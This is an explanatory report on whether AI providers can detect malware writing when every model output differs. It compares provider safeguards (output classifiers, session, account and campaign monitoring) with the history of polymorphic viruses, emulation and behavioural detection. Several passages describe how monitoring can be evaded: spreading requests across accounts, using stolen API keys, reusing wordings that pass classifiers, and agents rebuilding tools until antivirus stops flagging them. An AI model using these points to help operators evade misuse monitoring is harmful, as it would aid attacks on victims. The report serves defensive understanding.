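# Can model providers detect misuse when every generated malicious output is unique?

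## What is a provider trying to detect, and where can it look?

Model providers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that run large language models on their own servers and sell access to them. The models write computer programs on request, and some customers ask for malicious ones. Providers forbid this and try to detect it. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In 560 cases (67.3%), the account holder had used AI to prepare an attack, for example by writing malware.

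Antivirus companies' oldest tool is the signature, a fixed pattern that identifies a known malicious file. The pattern may be a sequence of bytes or a file hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. A signature works only if the same pattern appears again. Language models seldom write the same long program twice, so a provider could compare each new output with every malicious program its model had ever written and find no match. The problem concerns models that a provider hosts, because no provider sees the requests when someone runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, on a private machine.

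Suppose an operator asks a hosted model a thousand times for a program that steals saved passwords, and the model complies each time. The operator now has a thousand different programs that do the same job. An antivirus company that writes a signature for one of them may not recognise the other 999.

### Why the same request gives different programs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it samples one, meaning it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes the next probabilities from the text so far, including the new token, so an early difference, such as the name of a variable, can change much of what follows.

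Even a small chance of producing a less probable token at each step adds up quickly. If the model had a 99% chance of producing its most probable token at each of 500 steps, it would write the most probable text in full only about once in 150 attempts, and many programs are thousands of tokens long.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the answers identical but often doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent the same question to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave a birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Thinking Machines traced the cause to server load. A server processes requests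 in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size changes the order in which the chips add up numbers, and the resulting rounding errors can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. When the company used software that fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Exact matching would still be of some use with eighty distinct texts in a thousand answers, since most answers were repeats. But customers usually get the default randomness, and with some models they can't change it. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature setting. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message showing that a GPT-5 model rejects every value except the default of 1.

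The operator therefore needs no special tool to make the thousand programs differ, whereas polymorphic malware writers had to build an engine that re-encrypted the same body for each copy. Many people also call varied model output "polymorphic", but Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* that it can be closer to what malware researchers call metamorphic code, in which the whole program changes, with no constant body underneath.

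### Three meanings of "unique"

Two programs can differ in their bytes, structure or behaviour, and each of these differences defeats a different kind of matching.

| What differs | Matching that fails | What can still connect the programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bytes: the text of the code, including names, spacing and comments | File hashes, and any byte signature that covers a changed part | Similar structure, or a fragment that stays the same |
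| Structure: how the functions, loops and branches fit together | Comparison of code structure, and grouping of programs by similarity | What the programs do when they run |
| Behaviour: what the program does on a machine | Rules that look for a particular action or series of actions | The purpose in the request, and the customer who made it |

Changing one character gives a file a new hash, so every output can easily be unique in its bytes. That is weak evidence that the outputs are unique in the other two senses.

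Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, measured all three kinds of difference on harmless tasks. They gave ChatGPT 829 programming problems from three collections, repeating each problem five times in the same words, and compared the five resulting programs. The programs had little text in common. The longest sequence of tokens that two programs shared in the same order, allowing gaps, averaged between 22% and 42% of a program's length, depending on the collection. The programs were more alike in structure. Their syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest inside one another, had average similarities of 0.41 to 0.62, where 1 means identical.

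Behaviour seemed to vary most. For 48% to 76% of the problems, no test produced the same output from all five programs. Much of that variety came from errors, which can take many forms. The main experiments used GPT-3.5, whose programs passed on average only 16% of the tests in the hardest collection and 63% in the easiest. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such problems. An operator who wants passwords will also discard the programs that don't deliver any, and those that remain must all find stored passwords and get them off the machine. They may do this in different ways, but the shared task limits how much their behaviour can differ.

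Newer work suggests that a model's outputs vary less in their underlying method than in their wording. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) had 24 models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 competition problems and estimated how many distinct algorithms each set contained. Its score is 1 when all solutions are alike and rises to the number of solutions when none resemble each other. Human solutions scored 14.27 on average, and those of the most varied model scored 4.84. Pooling the output of all 24 models raised the score only to 6.69, and the models tended towards whichever approach was more popular among human programmers. Prompting can change this default behaviour. When prompted for variety, one model reached about 70% of the human score at equal sample size.

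At least one study of malicious programs had a similar result. Hortea and colleagues found that the variants a model wrote differed widely in structure, but a single static signature matched all of them. It would be rash to count on that elsewhere, since the result comes from one model and one program design.

Resemblance between outputs is not a sign of malice either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs from one model resemble each other substantially more than programs from different models do, and that changing the prompting strategy makes little difference. The thousand password stealers would presumably share this resemblance, as would the harmless programs the same model writes for other customers. The resemblance may therefore help to identify the model, but it does not reveal what the customer wanted.

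### Where a provider can look

At the narrowest level, a provider examines a single prompt and its output. It can judge their meaning, so it does not need a repeated pattern. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, that each monitor conversations in real time for a particular kind of harm. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Anthropic still uses hash matching for one purpose, to compare uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Exact matching suits this task because the offence is sharing a file that already exists.

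At this level, the provider can act before the customer has the program, which is a great advantage. Most measures at the wider levels come afterwards, and closing an account does not take back the programs the customer already has.

Besides the prompt and output, the provider can examine the API request. An API is the channel through which a customer's software calls the model, and each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. The provider can therefore record which key sent a request, when, and how many others came with it, and it can suspend a key used to break the rules. But the key doesn't show who wrote the prompt, because many customers build products on top of a model, and one key may carry the requests of thousands of people. Anthropic therefore advises its API customers to store an ID with every call and to consider assigning one to each user, so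 that they can trace a violation to a particular person.

The customer whose key is used in an attack may also be a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's billing system attributed that traffic to a legitimate customer.

A sequence of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request shows. One request for a program that reads stored passwords might come from the maker of a password manager. A thousand requests for the same program, with the previous version discarded each time, are harder to explain. To find such patterns in large volumes of traffic, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, looking for conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate. A suspicious sequence is usually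 flagged for further attention. An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automated action, with a queue of unclear cases for human reviewers.

An account contains all of one customer's sequences over weeks or months, so the provider can compare a sudden spike in activity with normal use. At this level, the provider can issue warnings or bans. Google likewise lists disabling malicious accounts among its measures against abuse of Gemini models, along with classifiers and protections within the model.

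But an operator may spread the thousand requests across many accounts so that none looks busy. The widest place a provider can look is therefore across groups of accounts. Providers sometimes act against several accounts as one operation. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) describes one such case, though those accounts spread propaganda and did not write malware. A provider that finds such a group can also warn others. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a cycle in which investigators find suspicious activity, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the classifiers, and share what they learned with governments and other companies.

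### What antivirus software sees instead

Antivirus software on a victim's computer has the finished file, can watch the program run, and may know where the file came from. It has no access to the conversation in which someone asked for the program, explained what it was for and requested changes. In the running example, each victim's computer might receive one of the thousand programs, while a provider whose model wrote them all has every program and every request.

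The provider, in turn, can't see what happens after its model produces an output. Anthropic banned an account whose holder was using its models to build a tool that would collect leaked passwords for internet-connected security cameras and break into the cameras. The company wrote that it did not know whether the tool was ever successfully deployed. A provider may also see only part of a program if the operator writes the rest by hand or with another company's model.

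Some companies can observe both how their models are used and what happens on victims' systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Google's observations of Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates intrusions into victims' systems. A provider can also receive requests from malware already in use, if that malware calls the provider's model as it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported AI-enabled malware in active operations that changes its behaviour partway through a run.

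### Catching an output, a session or a campaign

Whether detection works depends on what the provider claims to have caught. Suppose an output classifier has a recall of 90%, meaning it flags nine in ten malicious outputs. If the provider blocks every flagged output, the operator in the example still gets about a hundred password stealers and may need only one. Judged by outputs, detection has failed if the goal was to stop every copy.

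The same classifier looks much better if the aim is to catch the session (a run of related requests from one user), because the provider then needs to detect only some of the malicious outputs. If misses were independent, the chance that ten malicious outputs in a row would all pass unflagged would be one in ten billion. The true chance is higher, possibly much higher, because a wording that gets past the classifier once will probably get past it again. A single flag is also weak evidence for a ban, since harmless customers set off flags too.

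A campaign is the whole operation, including its tools, accounts, people and victims. In 2026, Anthropic disrupted a campaign that it attributed to Russian espionage and that had targeted more than 20 organisations. The group's toolkit included a program that stole passwords from browsers, Windows implants, a kit for attacking phones, a phishing platform and a console for managing hijacked accounts. A provider that caught only the sessions about the password stealer would have left most of the toolkit intact. When security products detected one of the tools, the group's AI agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concluded that static detection by itself no longer hinders such attackers much. But the group used Claude to rebuild the tools, so evading antivirus software created more traffic for the provider to inspect.

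A provider can break up a campaign without recognising a single malicious program, for instance after a tip from another company. The disruption can also come very late. The espionage group had already taken hundreds of gigabytes of data by the time it was disrupted.

Anthropic's study covers 832 banned accounts, including only those for which the company had enough detail to assess the attacker's techniques. One operator may have held several of these accounts, and each account may have produced one malicious program or thousands. Recall can't be calculated from this count because it excludes the accounts that escaped notice.

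## How did polymorphic malware defeat signatures, and what did emulation recover?

In 1990, only a few years after antivirus companies began selling signature scanners, a virus appeared whose copies had almost no bytes in common. Emulation later made most such viruses detectable again because one part of them never changed.

### Scanning for fixed strings

A computer virus, strictly speaking, is a program that copies itself into other programs. Early viruses added the same code to every program they infected. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how antivirus companies used this repeated code to detect them. A researcher who received a new virus looked for a sequence of instructions that appeared in every infected file and in no other program. The company added that sequence to its scanner as a signature, and the scanner searched each program on a customer's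 computer for it.

Searching whole files for hundreds of signatures was slow on the computers of the time, so antivirus companies searched only parts of each file. Most viruses were under 4 kilobytes long and sat at the beginning or end of the infected file, so a scanner could find the great majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Almost all viruses also took control at the entry point, the first instruction that runs when the program starts. Some scanners followed the code from there and searched only where it led.

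Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short decryption routine, which runs first and restores the body in the computer's memory. Most encrypted viruses used a new key for each infection, so the stored body differed each time. *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007) dates the first encrypted virus, Cascade, to 1988.

The decryption routine had to stay unencrypted because the processor ran it first, and it was the same in every copy. Companies could therefore take their signature from it. Nachenberg reports that this worked for most encrypted viruses because their routines usually contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes.

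A signature that short is more likely to match the wrong file. Some harmless programs also decrypt themselves, and a scanner may report one as infected, which Nachenberg calls false identification. A scanner can also correctly detect an infection but name the wrong virus. This misidentification matters because different viruses need different repairs. Konstantinou (2008), in *Metamorphic Virus*, notes that several viruses with different functions could carry the same decryption routine, so a scanner could not tell them apart by the routine alone.

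Some scanners reduced these errors with a further check called x-raying. Perriot and Ferrie's *Principles and practise of x-raying* describes it as a known-plaintext attack. The antivirus company has a decrypted copy of the virus body, so its scanner can work out which key would turn that body into the bytes in the suspect file. If one key accounts for all the bytes, the scanner has found the virus. The method depends on weak encryption, which a high percentage of encrypted viruses used.

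### A letter-shift example

Nachenberg illustrates encryption with written instructions for sending a fax, into which a virus has inserted its own lines. The virus disguises those lines by shifting each letter along the alphabet. In the simplified version below, the virus body is the phrase VIRUS INSTRUCTIONS, and each copy shifts the letters by a different number of places.

| Copy | Body as stored | Routine in an encrypted virus | Routine in a polymorphic virus |
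| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | WJSVT JOTUSVDUJPOT | Shift each letter back by 1 | Shift each letter back by 1 |
| B | XKTWU KPUVTWEVKQPU | Shift each letter back by 2 | For every character, take the one two places earlier in the alphabet |
| C | YLUXV LQVWUXFWLRQV | Shift each letter back by 3 | Count to ten, then move all letters forward by 23, starting again at A after Z |

A signature taken from the stored body of copy A will not match copy B or C. But in the encrypted virus, all three copies contain the words "Shift each letter back by", so a scanner can search for them. X-raying would also work. The real body begins with V, so if the scanner finds a W there, the shift must be one letter. It can then move the remaining letters back by one and check whether they make sense.

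The polymorphic virus rewords the routine for each copy. All three versions still produce the same phrase, but the longest string they share is "ter", which also occurs in many harmless sentences. "Count to ten" is filler, and the next copy could have different filler or none. A company could add all three routines to its signature list and still miss a fourth version.

Polymorphic viruses contain a mutation engine, which writes a new decryption routine for every infection and encrypts the virus's body to match. Random changes to the virus would usually break it, so the engine changes only how the routine is written and leaves the decrypted body the same. Nachenberg reports that the more complex engines could write "billions of billions of billions" of different routines.

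### From the 1260 virus to the Mutation Engine

Mark Washburn wrote the first polymorphic viruses in 1990, basing them on a virus called Vienna. One of them, 1260, took its name from the number of bytes it added to a file. Fridrik Skulason analyzed it in the March issue of Virus Bulletin (1990), a newsletter for antivirus specialists, and concluded that its variable decryption code made it impossible to produce a search pattern. The decryption code needed only a few instructions, but the virus scattered a random selection of useless ones among those instructions and could also change their order.

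According to Konstantinou, the longest sequence common to all files infected with 1260 was three bytes. *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, a history by the antivirus company Dr Solomon Software, puts the figure at two bytes for the first few of Washburn's viruses and one byte for a later one. A signature that short would have matched huge numbers of harmless programs. Virus Bulletin recalled in December 1992 that one specialist had called 1260 "impossible" when it appeared.

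To detect these viruses, a company had to write a small program that checked whether the start of each file could be one of the possible decryption routines. Many companies couldn't do this, because they had been taking their signatures from Virus Bulletin, IBM's scanner or competitors' products. Two years later, many products still failed to detect Washburn's viruses. The programs that companies did write caused more false alarms than an ordinary 24-byte signature, because a test broad enough to cover every form of the routine could also match an innocent file. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) says that companies often spent days or months working out how to detect a single polymorphic virus.

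Whale, also from 1990, was easier to detect than Washburn's viruses because it picked from a few dozen ready-made decryption routines instead of writing new ones. It was so large and complicated that some researchers spent weeks taking it apart, but a couple of dozen search strings were enough to detect it.

Washburn's viruses had few direct imitators, but the idea spread once other virus writers could get a ready-made engine. A Bulgarian virus writer who called himself Dark Avenger wrote the Dark Avenger Mutation Engine (MtE). Konstantinou dates its release to 1991, while Beaucamps places the first such engines in 1992. Yetiser (1992) explains in *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review* that the engine was a module of about 2 kilobytes, not a virus itself, that a programmer could attach to a simple virus to make it polymorphic. According to an introduction later added to Yetiser's report, 33 viruses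 used it. Konstantinou reports that only one byte stayed constant in the routines it generated, and that the position of this byte varied.

Vesselin Bontchev, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, tested scanners against the engine. Ször and Ferrie report in *Hunting For Metamorphic* that most scanners missed some of the infected files, occasionally as many as 10%.

If a scanner misses 10% of infected files, the number of undetected infections grows with each cleanup, because the virus spreads again from the files the scanner missed. Suppose all 1,000 programs on a computer are infected, and the owner replaces the 900 that the scanner catches with clean copies from a backup. The remaining 100 then reinfect those 900, and the next scan misses 90 of them, leaving 190 undetected. After ten rounds, the number is about 650. Ször and Ferrie warn that eventually every program could be infected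 without the scanner detecting any of them.

Yetiser's own tests suggest that such percentages need careful reading. Yetiser ran three scanners, one of them Yetiser's own, on 1,000 infected files for each of two viruses built with the engine. All three caught every copy of one virus, Dedicated. On the other, Pogue, the popular products SCAN and F-PROT had hit rates of 93.5% and 93.6%, but most of the shortfall was files they had flagged under the wrong name. SCAN missed no files outright and F-PROT missed three, although F-PROT's faster mode missed all 1,000. Yetiser's scanner made no errors on either virus.

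In a November newsgroup post, *Re: SCAN 95b doesn't find MtE in EXE files*, Stolz (1992) quotes Bontchev as saying that the tests could only prove a scanner unreliable, never reliable. A scanner that missed one copy in every thousand would still have about a 37% chance of a perfect score in a test of 1,000 files. Stolz thought a researcher could in principle do better by taking the engine apart, working out every routine it could write and proving that the scanner recognised them all. The number of routines was enormous but finite, because a fixed program had to produce them.

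Yetiser made partial progress by sorting the engine's output into four types. About 91% of the routines belonged to one type, and in 5.5% of cases the routine had no effect, leaving the virus body unencrypted. Three detection methods and one ordinary signature together detected every sample in the tests. But this work applied to only one engine, and Yetiser expected other virus writers to build more.

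### How generic decryption works

Emulation allowed companies to stop analysing every engine's routines. Beaucamps credits the technique to Eugene Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus researcher, in 1992. It took a few years to spread. Nachenberg, who worked at Symantec and calls it generic decryption, wrote in January 1997 that several companies had added it to their scanners over the previous two years.

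A scanner of this kind has three parts. The emulator is a simulated computer with its own processor and memory. The signature scanner searches for fixed strings, as older products did, but it looks in the simulated memory. The emulation control module sets how long the simulation runs.

When a user asks for a scan, the emulator loads the suspect program and runs it one instruction at a time from its entry point. The program can't harm the real computer, because everything it changes is in the simulation. If the file contains a polymorphic virus, the early instructions normally belong to or lead to the decryption routine, which starts to restore the virus body in simulated memory. At regular intervals, the signature scanner searches the memory the program has changed. Once enough of the body is readable, an ordinary signature matches.

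In the letter-shift example, the scanner would follow whatever instructions it found at the top of the page, write the result on a separate sheet and look there for VIRUS INSTRUCTIONS. It would not need to recognise the wording of the routine or know the size of the shift.

Emulation worked because a polymorphic virus had to decrypt its body to run, and the decrypted body was the same in every copy. More complicated encryption helped virus writers little, since the virus had to carry everything needed to undo it. Scanners could also take a longer signature from the body than from the decryption routine, which reduced false identifications, and they could use the whole body to identify the exact strain.

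Generic decryption also made defence much faster. Virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate engine, while a researcher with the new tools could add detection for the resulting virus in minutes or hours, by Nachenberg's estimate. Ször and Ferrie similarly describe most polymorphic viruses as "boring" by the time of their paper and say that most products dealt with them relatively easily, though some scanners had not survived the period. All three worked for Symantec, which sold antivirus software.

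### When should the emulator stop?

The control module has to limit how long it emulates each program, because most files are clean and no signature will ever match in them. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes of emulation per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but scanning a computer with 1,000 programs would then take more than three days. If the module instead stopped after 15 instructions, it could miss a virus whose routine began with instructions that did nothing.

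No perfect rule exists. Nachenberg compares the task to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no program can always do this for other programs. Antivirus companies had to settle for rules that were usually right, and in 1997 they had not agreed on which were best.

*Polymorphic virus detection module*, a US patent, describes how one family of rules worked. Researchers listed instruction sequences that were common in decryption routines, called boosters, and sequences that were rare in them, called stoppers. Several stoppers before any booster suggested an ordinary program, and the module would probably end the emulation. Stoppers after several boosters suggested that the routine had finished and the virus body was now running, so the module would search for signatures.

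These rules took a lot of work to maintain. A booster or stopper that helped the scanner detect one virus could make it miss another, so each change required retesting the scanner on every virus it had previously detected. Virus writers could also deliberately put stoppers into their decryption routines.

The patent's alternative was to record which instructions each known mutation engine never used. The module starts with a list of all known polymorphic viruses and, before emulation begins, removes any that could not have infected the file, for instance because the file is too small to contain them. It then checks each instruction the program runs and crosses off every virus whose engine would not have produced that instruction. When the list is empty, or the program has run a maximum number of instructions, the module stops and the scanner makes its final search. Most clean programs soon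 use instructions that rule out all the engines, so the scanner wastes less time on them. But the profiles help only with engines that researchers have already analysed, whereas the boosters and stoppers did not depend on any one engine.

### Where the simulation falls short

A decryption routine can take too long to emulate. Konstantinou notes that emulation is fast enough for short routines, but that long ones may need more than several minutes to decrypt even part of the virus body. Beaucamps sees this as a lasting advantage for virus writers, because a scanner shares the customer's computer with the customer's own work and has thousands of files to scan, while the virus has no such limit on its time.

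An emulator also never exactly matches a real computer. In Nachenberg's example, an emulator of the 80486 processor might fail to decrypt a virus containing instructions that worked only on the older 80286, although the virus could still spread on older machines. Emulating all the major processor versions would take about 20 runs per file, which would make the product too slow to use. Nachenberg's fallback was to write a separate detection program for each such virus, which is practical only while there are few of them.

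Windows was harder to emulate than the older DOS. By the time Ször and Ferrie were writing, a scanner could emulate DOS almost perfectly because it was simple and ran one task at a time. Windows runs many tasks at once, and its programs rely on large third-party libraries. Ször and Ferrie expected that any Windows emulator in a scanner would have to give up some accuracy for speed.

Some viruses behave differently from one run to the next. Ször and Ferrie mention viruses that copy themselves only on certain days, and imagine testing thousands of samples on a Sunday when all of them are active only from Monday to Friday. Other viruses do nothing without an internet connection. An emulator can simulate one, but it can't respond realistically to every request a program might send. Konstantinou reports that some malware changes its behaviour or doesn't run if it detects signs of a simulated machine.

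In all these cases the virus still has a constant body. A company that obtains a sample can run it on a real machine, find the body and write a detection program for that virus. Metamorphic malware varies the body as well.

### Metamorphic code

Beaucamps dates the first metamorphic viruses to 1997. In the letter-shift example, each copy of a metamorphic virus would be a newly worded set of plain sentences telling the reader to do the same things, with no coded phrase to restore. Ször and Ferrie explain that an emulator can take a snapshot of a polymorphic virus's fully decrypted body at some point while the virus runs, but a complex metamorphic virus never reaches such a point. Generic decryption therefore has nothing fixed to search for.

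Simple forms of metamorphism left much of the code unchanged. The Regswap virus of 1998 used the same instructions in every copy and changed only which registers, the processor's small storage slots, they used. A signature with gaps for the changing parts could still detect it. Ghost, discovered in May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which gave 3,628,800 possible orders, but search strings could still find it because the code inside each subroutine stayed the same. The Zperm family, from later in 2000, inserted and removed jumps and useless instructions throughout its code, so no search string could match it in the file or in memory.

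Emulation still helped because programs that do the same job must at some point make the same system calls. In one class of the ACG virus, the registers always held the same two values when the virus made a particular system call, so an emulator could pause there and check for them. Another virus, Evol, disguised its constant data differently in each copy but had to restore it before passing it to the operating system, and a scanner could examine memory at that point. Researchers had to study each virus to choose the right moment to check, and many companies did this badly or not at all. Ször and Ferrie found that most antivirus products still missed ACG from time to time, even though it appeared regularly in Virus Bulletin's product tests.

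According to Ször and Ferrie, a perfect scanner would have to undo the rewriting and recover the essential instructions from any copy. *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (Fiñones and Fernandez, 2006) explains how this could work for a virus called Etap or Simile. The scanner replaces groups of instructions with shorter equivalents until the different copies reduce to a common form. Fiñones and Fernandez call this the perfect solution for such viruses but very hard to implement. Searching for strings or telltale behaviour was easier, but it was prone to false alarms and could miss some copies.

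A metamorphic virus had to analyse and rewrite its own code to produce each new copy, so it could not make that code too tangled for itself to analyse. Konstantinou cites two researchers, Lakhotia and Kapoor, who call this limit the virus's Achilles' heel. A language model that writes each program from a fresh request does not have this limit. Metamorphic engines were also very hard to write. Konstantinou quotes a virus writer who said that even the smallest were about 20 kilobytes, some ten times the size of the Mutation Engine.

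This may be why metamorphic viruses never became common in those years. Ször and Ferrie had called the evolution of these viruses one of the great challenges of the decade, but in 2008 Konstantinou wrote that no real metamorphic virus had appeared in the wild since Simile in 2002. Antivirus companies therefore never had to show that they could handle metamorphic viruses in large numbers. Their success against polymorphic viruses, which depended on the virus body staying constant, is much better evidence of what emulation can do.

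### Most malware files appear only once

Polymorphism became routine. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017) studied reports from users of Norton antivirus software. Of the files known to be malware, 75% appeared on only one machine in 2012 and 86% in 2015.

The study counts two files as different if they differ by a single bit, and much of the variety was superficial, according to Li and colleagues. It came from cheap or free tools that compress or encrypt a finished program and wrap it in extra code. Antivirus companies still used emulators on customers' machines to unwrap the contents. Among 800 malware families, the 31% that spread only as files seen on a single machine produced over 80% of all such malware files. Another 60% of the families never used one-off files, so a signature could still protect the next victim.

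Harmless software was just as varied. Herley, Stokes and colleagues (2011), at Microsoft, collected file reports from 20.7 million Windows machines over 13 months. More than half of the files, malicious or not, appeared on only one machine. Li and colleagues explain that harmless files vary partly because Microsoft's .NET system often finishes translating a program on the user's computer, which gives each machine a slightly different file, and partly because some companies write a serial number or licence key into every copy they sell.

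In the Norton data, blocking every file that only one customer had would have stopped about 80 harmless files for each malicious one.

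## What did behavioural and reputation-based detection add?

Emulation could uncover a hidden virus body, but the scanner still had to recognise the code. Behavioural detection classifies a program by what it does, and reputation-based detection classifies a file by where it came from, how old it is and how widespread it is. Both can work when the code is new, because even a newly written password stealer has to read stored passwords and reach the victim's computer from somewhere. The main published tests of these methods date from 1996 to 2016, so their percentages describe the malware and products of those years.

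### Recording what a program normally does

A program has to make a request to the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. Each such request is a system call, so a monitor that records system calls captures most of what a program does to the rest of the computer.

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues used these records to detect break-ins. They borrowed the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. They recorded a program's normal behaviour and looked for departures from it, rather than describing attacks. They chose Unix programs that ran with full administrator rights because these could do the most damage and had a limited range of behaviour.

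Their method slides a window along the list of system calls and records which calls follow each call, and at what distance. Suppose a normal run consists of the calls open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap and close. With a window of four calls, the database records that the call right after "open" can be "read" or "getrlimit", that the call two places after it can be "mmap", and so on. If a later run has "open" in fourth place instead of "mmap", four of the run's 18 pairs of calls don't match the database, a mismatch rate of 22%.

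For sendmail, a program that delivers email, Forrest and colleagues built the database from 112 test messages chosen to cover every normal variation they could think of. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different entries, and almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other common programs were easy to tell apart from sendmail, with mismatch rates of about 5% to 32% for a window of six calls.

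Attacks were harder to separate from normal use. Four successful attacks, three on sendmail and one on a printing program, produced mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. But an accidental endless loop, in which two accounts forwarded their mail to each other, produced a rate of 1.8%. A threshold low enough to catch the attack at 0.3% would also have flagged the loop. The study set no threshold, so it gives neither a recall nor a false positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged).

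Forrest and colleagues expected to miss any attack during which the program made only its usual calls. They also expected to miss an intruder who logged in with someone else's password, and suggested that profiles of each user's habits might detect such intruders. Harmless changes to a program or its use were also a problem, because each database fitted one version of the program, set up and used in a particular way. They proposed that each site build its own database from test messages, local use or both.

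This approach works for a familiar program that someone has subverted. A new program has no record of normal behaviour, so a detector needs a general model of how harmless or malicious programs behave.

In *AccessMiner*, Lanzi, Balzarotti and colleagues (2010) tried to describe harmless program behaviour in general. They recorded more than 1.5 billion system calls from 242 applications on ten computers in normal everyday use. The calls varied so much that an unfamiliar sequence was poor evidence of malice. It could easily come from a new harmless application, or from an old one used in an unexpected way.

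Lanzi and colleagues therefore ignored the order of the calls and modelled the files and settings that programs accessed. Harmless programs typically write to their own folders and to temporary ones, while malware often alters other programs or important system settings. This model detected a large fraction of malware with very few false alarms, and with none after a few small adjustments. It could not detect malware that did not interfere with other software, such as a program that only sends spam until the computer restarts. The researchers thought catching such a program would also require rules about network traffic.

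### Matching known malicious behaviour

Kolbitsch, Milani Comparetti and colleagues (2009), in *Effective and Efficient Malware Detection at the End Host*, built their detection models from malware samples. They ran each sample in an emulated computer and recorded how data moved from one system call to another. They turned this record into a behaviour graph, in which each point is a system call and a link means that the output of one call became the input of a later one. A graph for the Allaple worm, for example, includes creating a file in the Windows system folder and then launching that file. The order of unrelated calls doesn't affect whether a program matches the graph.

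Tracking data through a running program was far too slow for a customer's computer. Kolbitsch and colleagues avoided this by extracting the few instructions the malware used to turn one system call's output into a later call's input. The detector on the customer's computer monitored only system calls. When the first call occurred, the detector ran the extracted instructions to predict a value, then checked whether the later call used it.

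Kolbitsch and colleagues took 563 samples from six malware families, built graphs from 300 of them and tested the detector on the other 263. It caught 92% of the 155 test samples whose variants were also in the training set but only 23% of the 108 from other variants, for an overall recall of 64%. The method generalised better than signatures, since 44 groups of graphs covered most of a training set that Kaspersky's scanner divided into 102 variants, but it did much less well against behaviour it had not recorded.

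The detector raised no false alarms while the researchers used five common programs, including Firefox and Notepad, for everyday tasks. When they turned off the check on complex data flows, all five programs triggered false alarms. Ordinary software evidently makes many of the same calls as malware, so the detector had to check how the calls were connected to tell the two apart. The extra work slowed most tasks by less than 10%, although compiling a program took 40% longer.

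Kolbitsch and colleagues named two main weaknesses in their method. Malware that does nothing harmful during the analysis yields no useful graph, and a graph stops matching if the malware's author finds a different way to do the same job. They thought the second problem manageable because redesigning malware this way took considerable manual work and was hard to automate. That was reasonable in 2009, but a language model can now do some of this work.

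### How much the choice of behaviour model matters

Five harmless programs are very few for a test of false alarms, but such small tests were typical of the field. *A Quantitative Study of Accuracy in System Call-Based Malware Detection* (Canali, Lanzi and colleagues, 2012) lists five earlier detectors whose developers had tested them on 5 to 18 harmless programs. All five seemed to work well, but each used a different description of behaviour, and nobody had compared these descriptions on the same data.

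Canali and colleagues compared 215 behaviour models containing more than 220 million patterns. The patterns differed in what they were made of, how many elements they had and how those elements had to appear. Some consisted of individual system calls, and others of "actions", higher-level operations such as reading a file that may take several calls. Either kind could include details such as the file's name.

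The researchers extracted patterns from 6,000 malware samples and discarded those that also matched harmless software, which included everything recorded on nine computers in everyday use. They then measured recall on 1,200 other malware samples and false positives on a tenth computer, and repeated the test until each of the ten computers had been used to measure false positives. They counted false positives by application rather than by run.

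| Pattern made of | How the elements must appear | False positive rate at 90% recall | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System calls | One directly after another | 31.7% | 4.1% |
| System calls with details | One directly after another | 15.8% | 43.3% |
| Actions | In any order | None reported | None reported |
| Actions with details | In any order | 0.4% | 97.3% |
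| Actions with details | In order, with gaps allowed | 0.0% | 99.2% |

Patterns of actions were the best of all at detecting malware when they included details, but almost useless without them. Every Windows program loads software libraries, so that action is only informative if the pattern includes which library was loaded. Bare sequences of system calls, the kind of information Forrest and colleagues had used, did badly at telling malware from harmless software in general.

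Making a single pattern stricter reduces its false alarms, but building a whole behaviour model from stricter patterns doesn't necessarily do the same. A short pattern often matches some harmless program and is discarded, while a longer version of it is kept and later flags a different harmless program. Patterns of more than about ten elements brought no further benefit, because they fitted the training samples too closely. Canali and colleagues concluded that reasoning alone can't identify the best model and that researchers have to test each one on a large amount of data.

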